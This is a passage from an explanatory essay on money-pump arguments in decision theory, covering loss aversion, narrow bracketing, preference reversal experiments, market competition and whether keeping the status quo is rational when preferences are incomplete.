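In the students' problem, B is D with $1,000 added to every result. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated from the choices of 25 graduate students that a gain of x dollars is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. If an agent with these values weights each result by its stated probability, it finds B as good as a sure gain of about $207, and D as good as a sure loss of about $721. It will therefore take $208 instead of B, and take D to avoid a sure loss of $722. Choosing B and the sure loss instead would have left it $70 better off at the same odds.

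The only people safe from this are those whose risk premium stays the same when all the prizes rise or fall by the same amount. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and people who care only about the average payout have it too. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that if anyone else brackets narrowly even in part, giving a little weight to each choice on its own, some pair of choices will leave her with a worse combination than she could have had.

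Constant loss aversion protects an agent against losing cycles when trades involve no risk, but it does not protect the agent here. Suppose λ is 2 and there is no diminishing sensitivity. The agent turns down a coin toss that would win it $600 or lose it $400, because the possible loss counts as 800. In a separate decision, it prefers an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing to a sure loss of $501. Together these choices leave it with an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The opposite choices would have given it an even chance of losing $901 or gaining $99, which is $99 better in either case. The agent has missed out on that $99, but no trader has taken it from the agent.

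Rabin and Weizsäcker tested their theory in a London laboratory, with small sums of real money, and in a survey of American adults, with large imaginary sums. Some participants saw the two decisions separately, and others saw the four possible combinations already added up.

| Pair of decisions | Average cost of the worse pair | Chose it when shown separately | Chose it when shown combined |
|---|---|---|---|
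| Original problem, real money | £0.10 | 28% | 0% |
| Original problem, survey | $10 | 66% | 6% |
| Even chances, including a bet with a possible gain or loss | $50 | 50% | 29% |
| Even chances, with less convenient amounts | $75 | 40% | 3% |

The third row is puzzling because adding up the outcomes should have made the mistake easy to avoid, and Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for it. In the other rows, nearly everyone avoided the worse pair once they saw the totals. People who were better at mathematics were not significantly less prone to narrow bracketing.

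Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate from the survey that people made about 89 percent of the decisions in isolation, and that a single pair of choices could cost the typical person about $183, with stakes ranging from a loss of $1,550 to a gain of $2,500.

### Many goods for one payment

A trader can also use diminishing sensitivity by adding a small fee to a large payment, where it should hurt less than it would by itself. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator, and whether they would drive 20 minutes to another shop to save $5 on the calculator. When the calculator cost $15, 68 percent said they would, compared with 29 percent when it cost $125. With the value function from 1992, adding $5 to a payment of $120 hurts about 40 percent less than paying $5 separately.

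This is why a trader could profit from Masatlioglu and Ok's agent, which bought 2,000 mugs at once but sold them one at a time. Tversky and Kahneman did not analyse this scheme, but we can use their estimates to calculate when it would be profitable.

Let n be the number of goods, g the value of gaining one of them, P the single payment for them all, and p the price the trader pays to buy back each good.

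1. The agent buys the bundle if n × g is greater than λ × P^0.88.
2. It sells a good back if p^0.88 is greater than λ × g.
3. The trader makes a profit if P is greater than n × p, or equivalently if P^0.88 is greater than n^0.88 × p^0.88.
4. At the best prices he can get, P^0.88 is just under n × g / λ and p^0.88 is just over λ × g. He therefore needs n × g / λ to be greater than n^0.88 × λ × g.
5. Dividing both sides by g and n^0.88, and multiplying by λ, gives the condition:

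> n^0.12 > λ²

With λ at 2.25, the right-hand side is about 5.06, so the trader needs about 741,000 goods to break even. If gaining each good is worth as much to the agent as gaining $1, the trader could sell 100 of them for about $75 but would have to pay about $251 to buy them back. With a million goods, he would make a profit of about 4 percent.

The threshold falls quickly if λ is smaller or if diminishing sensitivity is stronger. For any exponent a, the condition becomes n^(1−a) > λ².

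| Exponent | λ | Goods needed for a profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2.25 | About 741,000 |
| 0.88 | 1.5 | 861 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1,025 |
| 0.78 | 1.8 | About 200 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 26 |

The third row is Masatlioglu and Ok's agent. The fourth uses a set of estimates from Rabin and Weizsäcker's survey. Both sets of published estimates come from gambles with money, so they may not describe how people feel about goods.

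The trader could also take all the goods back at once and pay for them in n instalments, so that the agent feels one loss and n separate gains. If the goods are identical and the agent's sensitivity to losing them diminishes at the same rate, the condition becomes n^0.24 > λ². With the 1992 estimates, this reduces the number of goods needed from 741,000 to 861.

Even 200 goods is probably too many, because the calculation assumes that the agent feels each item as a separate gain. Someone who buys 200 small things at once is likely to think of them as one purchase. If the agent's sensitivity to the goods diminishes at the same rate as its sensitivity to money, treating the bundle as one gain removes the trader's advantage from selling it for one payment.

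### Chains of similar goods

The endowment effect may be weaker when two goods are alike. Munro and Sugden suggest that a consumer might be reluctant to swap chocolate for cola, but not to swap Cadbury chocolate for Nestlé, or Pepsi for Coke. They offer this as an intuition, without data. An agent that scores the change in each good separately cannot behave this way, because giving up a Cadbury bar counts as the same loss whatever the agent gets in return.

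A trader might therefore try to avoid the no-trade band by making every swap small. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates this with a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. Her preferences are circular, so a trader can move her from three lumps to two, then to one, then back to three.

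Loss aversion doesn't deter her from the first two swaps, because she gives up nothing she can taste. It can deter her from the last, which gives her a sweeter cup but adds two lumps. Suppose avoiding a lump is worth 1 to her and the sweeter taste is worth 2.5. Without loss aversion, she would pay up to 1 for each of the small swaps and 0.5 for the last. If losses count double (λ = 2), she will pay only up to 0.5 for each small swap, and the last brings a gain of 2.5 but a loss of 4. The trader would have to pay her more than 1.5 to accept it, but he could collect at most 1 from the first two swaps, so he would lose money. If the sweeter taste were worth 5, she would pay for all three swaps, and he would make almost 1.5 a round.

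Adding more steps that are too small to taste doesn't help him, because he earns at most 0.5 for each lump he removes, while each lump he puts back at the end counts as a loss of 2. The outcome depends on whether the taste is attractive enough to outweigh all the sugar that comes back at once.

The same limit doesn't apply if every swap in a cycle is between similar goods. If Munro and Sugden's intuition is right, an agent might trade around a circle of chocolate brands without resistance. If the cycle included cola, the agent would have to swap chocolate for cola and later swap back to chocolate, so it would resist at least twice. But a lack of resistance makes the agent exploitable only if its preferences among the brands are circular.

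*Rational Choice with Category Bias* (Maltz, 2015) presents a model in which the agent is never exploitable. The agent first finds the best available option in the same category as the one it holds. That option becomes its reference point and determines which other options it will consider. It then chooses the best of these according to a fixed ranking. Within a category, it has no bias towards what it already has.

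In this model, repackaging can change what the agent chooses. Maltz imagines someone in a poorly paid academic job who, if she were unemployed, would rank a consulting job first and a well-paid academic job second. If the consulting job is the only alternative on offer, she may take it. But if the well-paid academic job is also available, she may take that instead, because its availability makes her less willing to leave academia. Someone could therefore steer her away from her first choice by adding an option, but could not lead her through a losing cycle, because she only moves to jobs higher in the fixed ranking, whatever the categories are.

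It is also unclear how people divide goods into categories. Maltz suggests treating brands as categories to explain brand loyalty, which would put Cadbury and Nestlé in separate categories.

### The same gamble in different words

Maltz bases his model on experiments in which people showed status-quo bias when choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, or between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds. They showed none when both options were gambles with known odds, so people may not resist much when a trader offers to swap one such gamble for another. The trader can profit by making the new prize slightly smaller instead of asking for cash.

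The trader still needs the agent's preferences to go in a circle, and a change of wording can make them do so. Tversky and Kahneman offered one group a choice between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45, and 58 percent chose the $45 gamble. Another group considered the same odds presented as a two-stage game. The game had a 75 percent chance of ending immediately with no prize. Otherwise, the player would get either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, and had to choose between them before the game began. In this group, 74 percent chose the $30.

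The two problems are identical, because 80 percent of 25 percent is 20 percent. Tversky and Kahneman think people ignored the first stage, which was the same for both options, and then treated the $30 as certain. One participant in ten played for real money. If the two groups had similar tastes, at least 32 percent of people would choose the $45 gamble in the first description and the $30 gamble in the second.

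A trader could offer to swap such a person's $30 gamble for the $45 one, with the prize slightly reduced. He could then describe her new gamble as a two-stage game and offer her a "sure" $30, less a few cents, if she reached the second stage. She would be back where she started with a smaller prize. But the description that makes the $30 attractive may also make it feel like a sure sum. If so, she would be choosing between a gamble and money, and the experiments did find status-quo bias in such choices.

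Showing people both descriptions may help them less than adding up the outcomes did in the paired decisions, where everyone could see that B and C were better. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people who notice they have contradicted themselves after seeing both descriptions still have no obvious way to tell which preference to give up.

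## Have experimenters or markets actually pumped people with such preferences?

People contradict themselves about gambles even when nobody changes the wording, and experimenters have tried to turn one of these contradictions into a working money pump. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed students pairs of bets like this one:

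- Safer bet: a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

The safer bet and the long shot each pay just under $4 on average. Many people choose the safer bet, yet ask a higher price to sell the long shot. Psychologists call this preference reversal. In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. No real money was at stake. Of these students, 73 percent priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. Only 17 percent ever did the opposite, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher.

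Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. People adjust too little, so they overprice the long shot, which needs a much larger adjustment than the safer bet. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the prize has less influence.

### A pump that starts with the wrong price

In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for points worth between 80 cents and $8 in total. Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed 11 who had reversed and tried to talk them out of it. One of these interviews, from May 1968, survives in Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*. The student had chosen the safer bet three times, but his final selling prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the long shot. In the transcript, Lichtenstein takes him through these trades:

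1. She sells him the long shot for 550 points.
2. She swaps it for the safer bet, which he prefers.
3. She buys the safer bet from him for 401 points, one more than he had asked.

She now has both bets again and 149 of his points. The student noticed at the second step that he was losing money.

But the 550 points in the first step were his selling price, and he had never said he would pay that much. Lichtenstein told him that if he thought the bet was worth 550 points, he should be willing to pay her that much for it, and he agreed this was reasonable. Someone with an endowment effect would pay less than his selling price. To make a profit at his real prices, she would have needed him to pay more than 400 points for a bet that loses about two times in three and pays 385 on average.

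The second experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic suggests how much this matters, because it asked for buying prices.

| | Selling prices, imaginary bets | Buying prices, imaginary bets | Selling prices, real bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet: how often they priced the long shot higher | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Chose the long shot: how often they priced the safer bet higher | 6% | 27% | 11% |

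In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets' average payout, while selling prices for safer bets averaged 7 cents less. A trader who could both buy and sell at these prices would therefore make about $3.60 a round. In the second experiment, buying prices for long shots were a few cents below the average payout. If the trader had to sell long shots at those prices, he would make almost nothing. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different students and different bets.

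There is also evidence that people would refuse the first trade. *Third-generation prospect theory*, by Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden, cites a 1990 experiment in which Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that most reversals involve overpricing the long shot. Someone who overprices a bet would rather have its stated price in cash than the bet itself, so they would not pay that price to get the bet.

Economists often treat preference reversal as a cycle of preferences, as Bikhchandani and Segal (2018) do in *Regret in the Small and in the Large*. The argument assumes that a selling price is exactly as good as the bet. The student then finds the safer bet as good as 400 points and the long shot as good as 550. Since he prefers the safer bet, he seems to prefer 400 points to 550. But he set each price as the owner of that bet, and he chose between the bets when he owned neither. If ownership affects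 his preferences, they need not form a cycle for any single holding.

Of the 11 students, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything. A person can safely keep all three answers as long as he doesn't let anyone use his selling price as a buying price. The student in the transcript said that the pattern of his answers "ain't so good". He still thought he would be happier playing the safer bet, and he did not want to part with the long shot for 399 points.

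### When the reference point is a bet

Prospect theory originally measured gains and losses from a fixed amount of money, so it could not describe someone who owns a bet and is thinking of selling it. Schmidt and colleagues allow the owned bet to be the reference point. For each possible outcome, the owner compares what the new bet would give her with what the old one would have given her. For example, someone who swaps one raffle ticket for another gains the prize if the new ticket wins and loses it if the old one does. If she is loss averse, she would rather keep her ticket. Bar-Hillel and Neter found that people do refuse such swaps, even when offered a small payment.

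Loss aversion helps to explain preference reversal. Selling a bet means giving up the prize if the bet wins, and the long shot has the larger prize, so loss aversion raises its selling price more than the other bet's. When the agent owns neither bet and chooses between them, every outcome is a gain or nothing, so loss aversion has no effect.

To see what this means for a money pump, suppose the safer bet is an 80 percent chance of $10 and the long shot is a 20 percent chance of $35. Suppose also that an agent counts losses twice as heavily as gains, has no diminishing sensitivity to either, and takes probabilities at face value.

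| | Safer bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | $8.00 | $7.00 |
| Buying price | $6.67 | $3.89 |
| Selling price | $8.89 | $11.67 |

The agent's selling price for the long shot is $11.67 because the gain and loss from selling balance at that price. Selling brings an 80 percent chance of gaining $11.67 and a 20 percent chance of ending up $23.33 worse off. The expected gain is 0.8 × 11.67 = 9.33, and the expected loss, counted double, is 2 × 0.2 × 23.33 = 9.33. The agent would choose the safer bet but asks more for the long shot, so it shows preference reversal.

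If the agent agreed to buy at its own selling price, the trader in the interview script would make $2.78 a round. At the agent's actual prices, the trader can charge at most $3.89 for the long shot and must pay at least $8.89 for the safer bet, so he loses $5. The agent would also refuse the middle step, swapping the long shot for the safer bet. If separate draws decide the two bets, the swap brings an average gain of $6.40 and an average loss of $5.40, which the agent counts double, as $10.80.

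No other series of trades would pump the agent either, because the earlier proof for constant loss aversion also applies here, with average payouts in place of base values. An agent can therefore show preference reversal even though it cannot be money-pumped.

The proof fails if the agent also has diminishing sensitivity or gives small probabilities too much weight. Schmidt and colleagues use both to explain reversals across the full range of bets in the experiments. For agents of this kind, they prove only the weaker result that, if λ is above 1, an agent that has swapped one bet for another will not want to swap straight back. This rules out a two-step pump, but not a longer one.

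Schmidt and colleagues don't claim that their theory explains every reversal. If loss aversion were the only cause, the usual reversals should disappear when people state buying prices. They should remain if people simply started from the prize and adjusted too little. Schmidt and colleagues cite three studies, including Jeff Casey's *Reversal of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1991), as showing that buying prices tend to make the usual reversals rarer and the opposite ones more common. Sometimes the usual pattern vanishes completely. But in Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, 46 of 66 students still made the usual reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one.

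Opposite reversals are not easy for the trader to exploit. Someone who chooses the long shot but states a higher buying price for the safer bet will pay that price for the safer bet, and she may then swap it for the long shot. But the trader then has to buy the long shot back, and she will want her selling price for it.

### Forced losses and repeated markets

Later researchers studied what happens when reversals cost people money. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, connected reversals with arbitrage, which is riskless profit from inconsistent prices. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran a money pump in the laboratory. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, explain that the participants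 whose choices and prices were inconsistent had to make a cycle of losing trades. They quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and did the same with new pairs of bets.

These trades were compulsory, so they don't show that a trader could have persuaded anyone to make them. An endowment effect protects people by making them refuse trades, which these participants could not do. Any experiment that held people to one price for both buying and selling would have the same problem, because it would remove the no-trade band.

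People may not need to lose money to learn. Loomes and colleagues describe work by Cherry and Shogren in which hypothetical examples of money pumps had much the same effect as real losses. In a related study with Crocker, what people learned carried over to imaginary lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly lowered the value they put on the long shot.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that much can be learned from this about ordinary markets. They argue that outside the laboratory, people usually meet an obvious money pump only in a confidence trick, and that a simple rule, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, probably protects them. Loomes and colleagues therefore ran repeated markets without a pump. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversal persisted.

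This made people in those markets easier to exploit, because their valuations still conflicted while the gap that would have stopped a trader from exploiting the conflict had narrowed. List's experienced dealers had also lost their reluctance to swap, though nobody tested whether their preferences conflicted. However, an earlier market experiment by Cox and Grether found that reversals became less lopsided and somewhat rarer. Loomes and colleagues suspect that its participants were copying past prices. The market price in that auction was lower than most sellers had asked, so copying it would have lowered the inflated prices of long shots in particular.

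Reversals may also be too unreliable for a trader to exploit repeatedly. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, compiled results from many experiments. People reversed in 41 percent of cases when the outcomes of the bets did not affect their pay and 36 percent when they did. Tying pay to outcomes therefore barely reduced reversals, but it changed their pattern to one that stable preferences and random mistakes could explain. If that explanation is right, a trader who sells someone the long shot can't count on her to make the next mistake the pump requires.

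A money pump might be harder to run with larger sums. Bikhchandani and Segal discuss regret theory, in which people compare what they got with what another choice would have brought them. Missing out on $8 may hurt more than twice as much as missing out on $4, because a $4 difference hardly registers, and this can produce circular preferences. But a $4,000 difference is hard to ignore, so the preferences may no longer be circular if all the amounts are a thousand times larger.

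### Competition between traders

The dean in the first example could charge $20 for each swap because the candidate had nobody else to deal with. If a second dean could offer the same contracts, the two would undercut each other until neither made a profit. Laibson and Yariv prove in *Safety in Markets* that such competition protects consumers even if they have unusual preferences and mistaken beliefs about what they will do later. A monopolist could exploit some of these consumers, but in a competitive market no series of trades leaves them strictly worse off.

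This result comes from competition, not reference dependence. The theorem covers preferences that are separable over time, meaning that what someone consumes in one period doesn't affect how she values consumption in another. It therefore doesn't cover an agent whose latest trade becomes the reference point for the next. Competition should still push down the fees such an agent pays, but the agent could keep trading in a circle.

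Trading in a circle costs money even if nobody profits from it, because someone has to pay for deliveries and paperwork. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, include such transaction costs and find that a losing series of trades is then plausible only if people mispredict their own future behaviour. Loewenstein and Adler's students made this kind of mistake when they did not expect to become attached to their mugs. Competition also protects people only if they switch to the cheaper trader, and status-quo bias may keep them with the more expensive one.

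### Unlimited profits from gambles

In *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) model a firm that sells gambles and cares only about its average profit. Under almost every version of prospect theory in use, the firm can make as much as it likes from a single consumer.

Suppose an agent has Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, an exponent of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25, and one of the probability-weighting curves that Schmidt and colleagues consider realistic (β = 0.6). This agent will pay $100 for a one-in-a-million chance of winning $3.1 million, because it gives that chance about 250 times its proper weight. The ticket pays out $3.10 on average, so the firm's expected profit is about $97. Doubling both the price and the prize doubles that profit, and the agent's preferences set no limit on how far the firm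 can go.

This is possible because the agent exaggerates small chances. If it weighted probabilities accurately, it would pay $100 only for a ticket worth at least about $1,650 on average. Loss aversion makes the scheme slightly less profitable, since without it the agent would pay $100 for a ticket worth about $1.20 on average. Liu, Miller and Psomas, in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, similarly find that a seller can raise unlimited revenue with extreme lotteries that attract a mildly optimistic buyer.

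An agent that takes probabilities at face value will accept a different offer, in which it receives $1 for taking on a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2.6 million. That chance costs it $2.60 on average. It accepts because its sensitivity to losses diminishes as they grow, an effect that does depend on the reference point. The extra weight it gives all losses isn't enough to offset the diminishing sensitivity.

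Neither scheme is a money pump, because the agent makes one bad purchase and never returns to where it started. Competition might not help either. Azevedo and Gottlieb show that for any lottery a firm could offer, there is another that both the firm and the consumer would prefer. A rival could always make a more tempting offer, so the market never reaches the kind of equilibrium that protects Laibson and Yariv's consumers.

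## Is it rational to keep what one has when the options cannot be ranked?

Every agent discussed so far could rank any two options, even if its ranking changed with what it held. The economist Michael Mandler explains people's reluctance to trade without assuming that their preferences change in this way. He supposes that a person has one lasting but incomplete set of preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. When she cannot rank an offer against what she has, she keeps what she has. Economists call this rule status-quo maintenance.

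Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that if preferences change with holdings, a person becomes a separate agent with each set of holdings. Many claims about her preferences then cannot be tested, and nobody can tell whether a decision made her better or worse off. The agent in Munro and Sugden's losing cycle, for example, had gained 7 by its own scoring when it returned to where it began. If preferences stay fixed but leave some options unranked, we can judge every trade by the same standard. Mandler adds that keeping the status quo is then consistent with self-interest, so we have no reason to expect people to stop doing it.

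### How gaps produce a no-trade band

In *Economics without Preferences* (2025), Mandler suggests that gaps in a person's ranking arise when goods offer different kinds of benefit. She may then have several attitudes toward a trade, which can conflict, and may approve it only if all of them are favorable. We can represent each attitude by a utility function, which gives every option a score. She prefers x to y only if every function scores x higher.

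Suppose a student has two attitudes toward a mug. On one, it is worth $3 to her, because her cupboard is full. On the other, it is worth $7, because it would remind her of her university. A bar of chocolate is worth $5 to her on both. She will buy a mug only for less than $3 and sell one only for more than $7. She will also keep whichever of the two goods she starts with, as most of Knetsch's students did, because each swap is worse on one of her attitudes. The $4 gap between her buying and selling prices equals the difference between her two valuations of the mug, with no extra weight given to losses.

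She can still rank many other pairs, and would happily give up either good for $10. Mandler's own example is someone comparing two jobs, one with a higher salary and a longer commute. This person may be sure that a trivial wage would not make up for the extra driving, but unable to say exactly what wage would.

Truman Bewley applied the same idea to gambles with unknown odds. In his theory, a person has a set of probabilities instead of one, and prefers a gamble only if it is better on every probability in the set. His inertia assumption is that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer in this sense. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if a new product succeeds, and its owner thinks the chance is somewhere between 30 and 50 percent. If she cares only about the average payout, she will sell only for more than $5, while someone with the same beliefs and no ticket will buy only for less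 than $3.

### Telling gaps from loss aversion

In *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model*, Gerasimou (2015) turns this explanation into a model of choice with a single set of preferences, which may leave some options unranked but never form a cycle. An owner gives up what she has only for an option she prefers to it, and only if she prefers no other available option to that one. Her choice between unranked options can therefore depend on which one she already owns, but ownership never overrides a preference.

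Loss aversion can lead a student to keep her mug even though she values chocolate slightly more. In Gerasimou's model, by contrast, a student who would reliably choose the chocolate when she owns neither will also swap her mug for it. Knetsch's results don't show which account is right, because each of his students made only one choice.

People who cannot rank their options sometimes choose nothing. Gerasimou gives the example of an uninsured person with several policies to choose from. He reports that people put off choosing in 20 to 45 percent of cases in the relevant studies. Most of those studies used hypothetical questions, but Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues also observed people putting off choices in a laboratory with real incentives.

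*Choices Without Preferences* (2025) reports a survey of 470 undergraduates that tests the two explanations more directly. Each student answered one of four questions, imagining either trading a university mug or choosing between the mug and some money.

| Situation | Question | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the mug | Would sell it for any amount above | $11.23 |
| Chooses between mug and money | Would take the money above | $9.50 |
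| Chooses between mug and money | Would take the mug below | $7.36 |
| Could buy the mug | Would buy it for any amount below | $7.02 |

Loss aversion doesn't predict a difference between the two groups of choosers, since neither owned the mug. Their answers differed by $2.14, about half the gap between sellers and buyers. *Choices Without Preferences* attributes this difference to people's reluctance to commit themselves when they are unsure of a value. An earlier Italian study found something similar with the word "tall". On average, people put the shortest tall man at 181.5 cm and the tallest man who is not tall at 160.5 cm. They were apparently unwilling to call the men in between either tall or not tall.

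Ownership could explain the larger gap between sellers and buyers, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and no one traded a real mug.

The survey also weakens the objection that choosers would not price a mug so much like buyers if Gal's theory of inertia were right. Choosers in the survey priced it like buyers only when the question was about taking the mug. When the question was about taking the money, their prices were closer to those of sellers.

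Gaps in people's preferences alone don't easily explain why the buying ranges in Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes's study tended to lie below the selling ranges. If people were merely unsure what a good was worth, the two ranges should have covered the same prices. Years of trading might also have filled the gaps in the preferences of List's experienced collectors among sports cards, but that would not explain why they readily swapped mugs and chocolate too.

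### From A to B to A−

Gaps in an agent's preferences can expose it to a money pump even if those preferences are not cyclic. Let A be the student's mug, A− the same mug with 50 cents less in her pocket, and B the chocolate. She prefers A to A−, but she can't rank B against either, because she values A− at $2.50 under one attitude and $6.50 under the other.

Suppose a woman who owns a mug cannot rank it against some chocolate, and thinks any choice between unranked options is acceptable. A trader offers her the chocolate for the mug, and she accepts. He then offers the mug back for the chocolate plus 50 cents, and she accepts that too. She has paid for something she could have kept for free. Her attitudes conflict as much as before, so he can repeat the trades.

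Status-quo maintenance prevents this, because she refuses to give up the mug in the first place. If she started with the chocolate instead, she would refuse the second trade. The rule also protects an agent from longer series of trades:

1. The agent accepts a trade only if it strictly prefers the new option to the one it holds.
2. Suppose a series of such trades leads from A to A−.
3. The agent also prefers A to A−, so its preferences form a circle.
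4. If its preferences contain no circle, no such series exists.

The agent doesn't need to know which offers are coming or how any particular pair of options compares. Mandler concludes that people who cannot rank all their options endanger even the goals they are clear about if they choose arbitrarily, and that keeping what they have is the most obvious way to remove the danger.

Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* recommends the same rule as a reasonable heuristic. Handfield is replying to the philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who claim that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. He suggests that an agent might instead regard some of the options as incommensurate, so that none is better than the others.

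### What a holding is allowed to change

Masatlioglu and Ok give the current holding a similar role. In their general model, the agent first discards any option that does not appeal to it given what it currently holds, then chooses the remaining option that is highest in a fixed ranking.

They illustrate one assumption with someone who must take a job in Boston or San Diego, or else become homeless. Homelessness is so bad that it shouldn't affect which job she picks. But if she already works in New York and wants to leave, her current job might make Boston look better than San Diego, or the reverse. Their model excludes this influence, and they acknowledge that excluding it may be unrealistic.

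Because of this restriction, the agent only moves up its fixed ranking, so nobody can money-pump it. It always shows status-quo bias, but its selling price need not exceed its buying price, so it can be safe without a no-trade band in its prices.

### When A+ can be reached only through B

The rule makes an agent miss a worthwhile trade when she can reach it only by first making a trade she can't rank. Suppose the student has the mug (A) and the trader offers her the chocolate for it. He will then offer anyone who holds the chocolate the mug plus 50 cents (A+). She refuses the chocolate and never gets the second offer, so she ends with A when she could have had A+.

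Even if someone gave her the chocolate, she would refuse the second trade, because A+ is worth only $3.50 on one of her attitudes. Her choices look circular, since she keeps A when she could have B, keeps B when she could have A+, and would take A+ over A. But a trader cannot exploit them, because two of the three are refusals to trade.

Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, a chapter of the same book, uses this distinction to defend such people. If preferences are judgements about what is good for a person, they may be incomplete. If preferences are whatever she chooses, they may be intransitive, meaning that her choices don't fit a single ranking. Either way, he argues, she can protect herself from harm by keeping what she has unless something unambiguously better is available. The endowment effect and the gap between buying and selling prices then result from rationality rather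 than violate it.

"Harm" here has to mean ending up worse off than at the start. The student who misses A+ isn't harmed in this sense, but she has done worse by her own preferences than she could have. If she had known about both offers, her refusal would be hard to call rational.

### Holding several goods at once

The rule works well in simple choices like the one in Knetsch's classroom. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, identified subtler problems that can arise when an agent holds more than one good and trades them separately.

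Suppose someone has two phones and scores each out of 10 for battery and camera. She can rank one phone above the other only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one.

| | Battery | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| First phone | 8 | 2 |
| Second phone | 2 | 8 |
| Offered for the first phone | 3 | 9 |
| Offered for the second phone | 9 | 3 |

She refuses to trade her first phone because the replacement has a worse battery, and her second because the replacement has a worse camera. If she had accepted both offers, one of her new phones would have had a better camera and battery than her old second phone, and the other would have had a better camera and battery than her old first phone. The two trades together would clearly have left her better off, even though she could not rank either one by itself.

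*Choices Without Preferences* used a computer simulation to measure how much such missed chances matter. Each simulated agent held two goods, scored on two qualities as in the phone example. In each of 50 rounds, it could exchange one of them for a random new good. When the options could not be ranked, some agents chose at random and others kept what they had. A third group followed precedent, choosing at random the first time and then sticking to that choice and everything it implied.

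Across a million runs, agents that followed precedent ended with a definitely better pair of goods than status-quo agents only 0.34 percent of the time, and never with a worse pair. Status-quo agents often did better than agents that chose at random and did worse only 0.24 percent of the time.

Following precedent requires a good memory, whereas an agent that maintains the status quo only needs to know what it holds now. When the agents that followed precedent had a 1 percent chance of forgetting each precedent in every round, the status-quo agents sometimes did better. At 10 percent, the status-quo agents' advantage was much larger.

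These figures don't show how well the rule would do against a trader who chooses his offers deliberately. In the simulation, the two agents being compared got the same random offers whatever they held, so an agent that turned down B for one of its goods could still be offered A+ for it later. A trader who offers A+ only to agents that already hold B could make agents that refuse B miss A+ as often as he liked, though he would be giving money away.

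### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

The main case against preferential gaps, where a person can't rank two options, is in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where Gustafsson argues that rational preferences must be complete. He first distinguishes a gap from indifference. If someone is indifferent between an apple and an orange, having to give up a penny with either one makes her prefer the other, but if she can't rank them, a small enough change leaves them unranked. He points out that without this difference, it would not matter in practice whether preferences were complete.

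Gustafsson accepts that the trader cannot count on the agent to trade A for B and then B for A−. The agent may decide to keep B, in which case the trader has only swapped one good for another. But an agent that makes both trades ends up with A−, which is worse than the A it could have kept, so he asks which trade was the mistake.

Gustafsson argues that the second trade, B for A−, can't be the mistake. By then A is no longer available, so its loss shouldn't affect the choice, and A− is no worse than B. The mistake must therefore be the first trade, A for B. Whether that trade is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so taking B is a mistake even if the agent then keeps it. Gustafsson concludes that an agent with gaps in its preferences should keep A, as status-quo maintenance also recommends. He sees this as a precaution, because taking B might lead to something worse than A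 and cannot lead to anything better.

He then uses this precaution to build a money pump. The agent holds A and knows that it will get up to four offers, one after another. The offers stop once it accepts one.

1. Pay a small fee and keep A, which leaves it with A−.
2. Pay twice the fee and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B−, a slightly worse version of B.

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps A for free. It reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where it can't rank A against B− and so might take either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. So it would accept the third offer as a precaution.

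At the second offer, the agent chooses between paying the double fee and ending up with B. It cannot rank these options, so it might pay. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it the double fee and could not lead to anything better than paying the single fee, so it pays the single fee at once.

An agent that follows status-quo maintenance, and knows that it will, refuses all four offers. It would keep A at the fourth offer, so it can refuse the third without risking B−. It has no reason to take B or to pay either fee.

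Gustafsson says an agent can't escape his argument for precaution just by being certain that it will follow some fixed rule for unranked options, because the argument makes no assumption about what the agent expects. The agent would escape only if breaking its rule at the last step were irrational. Gustafsson denies that it is, because he thinks the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still ahead, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability.

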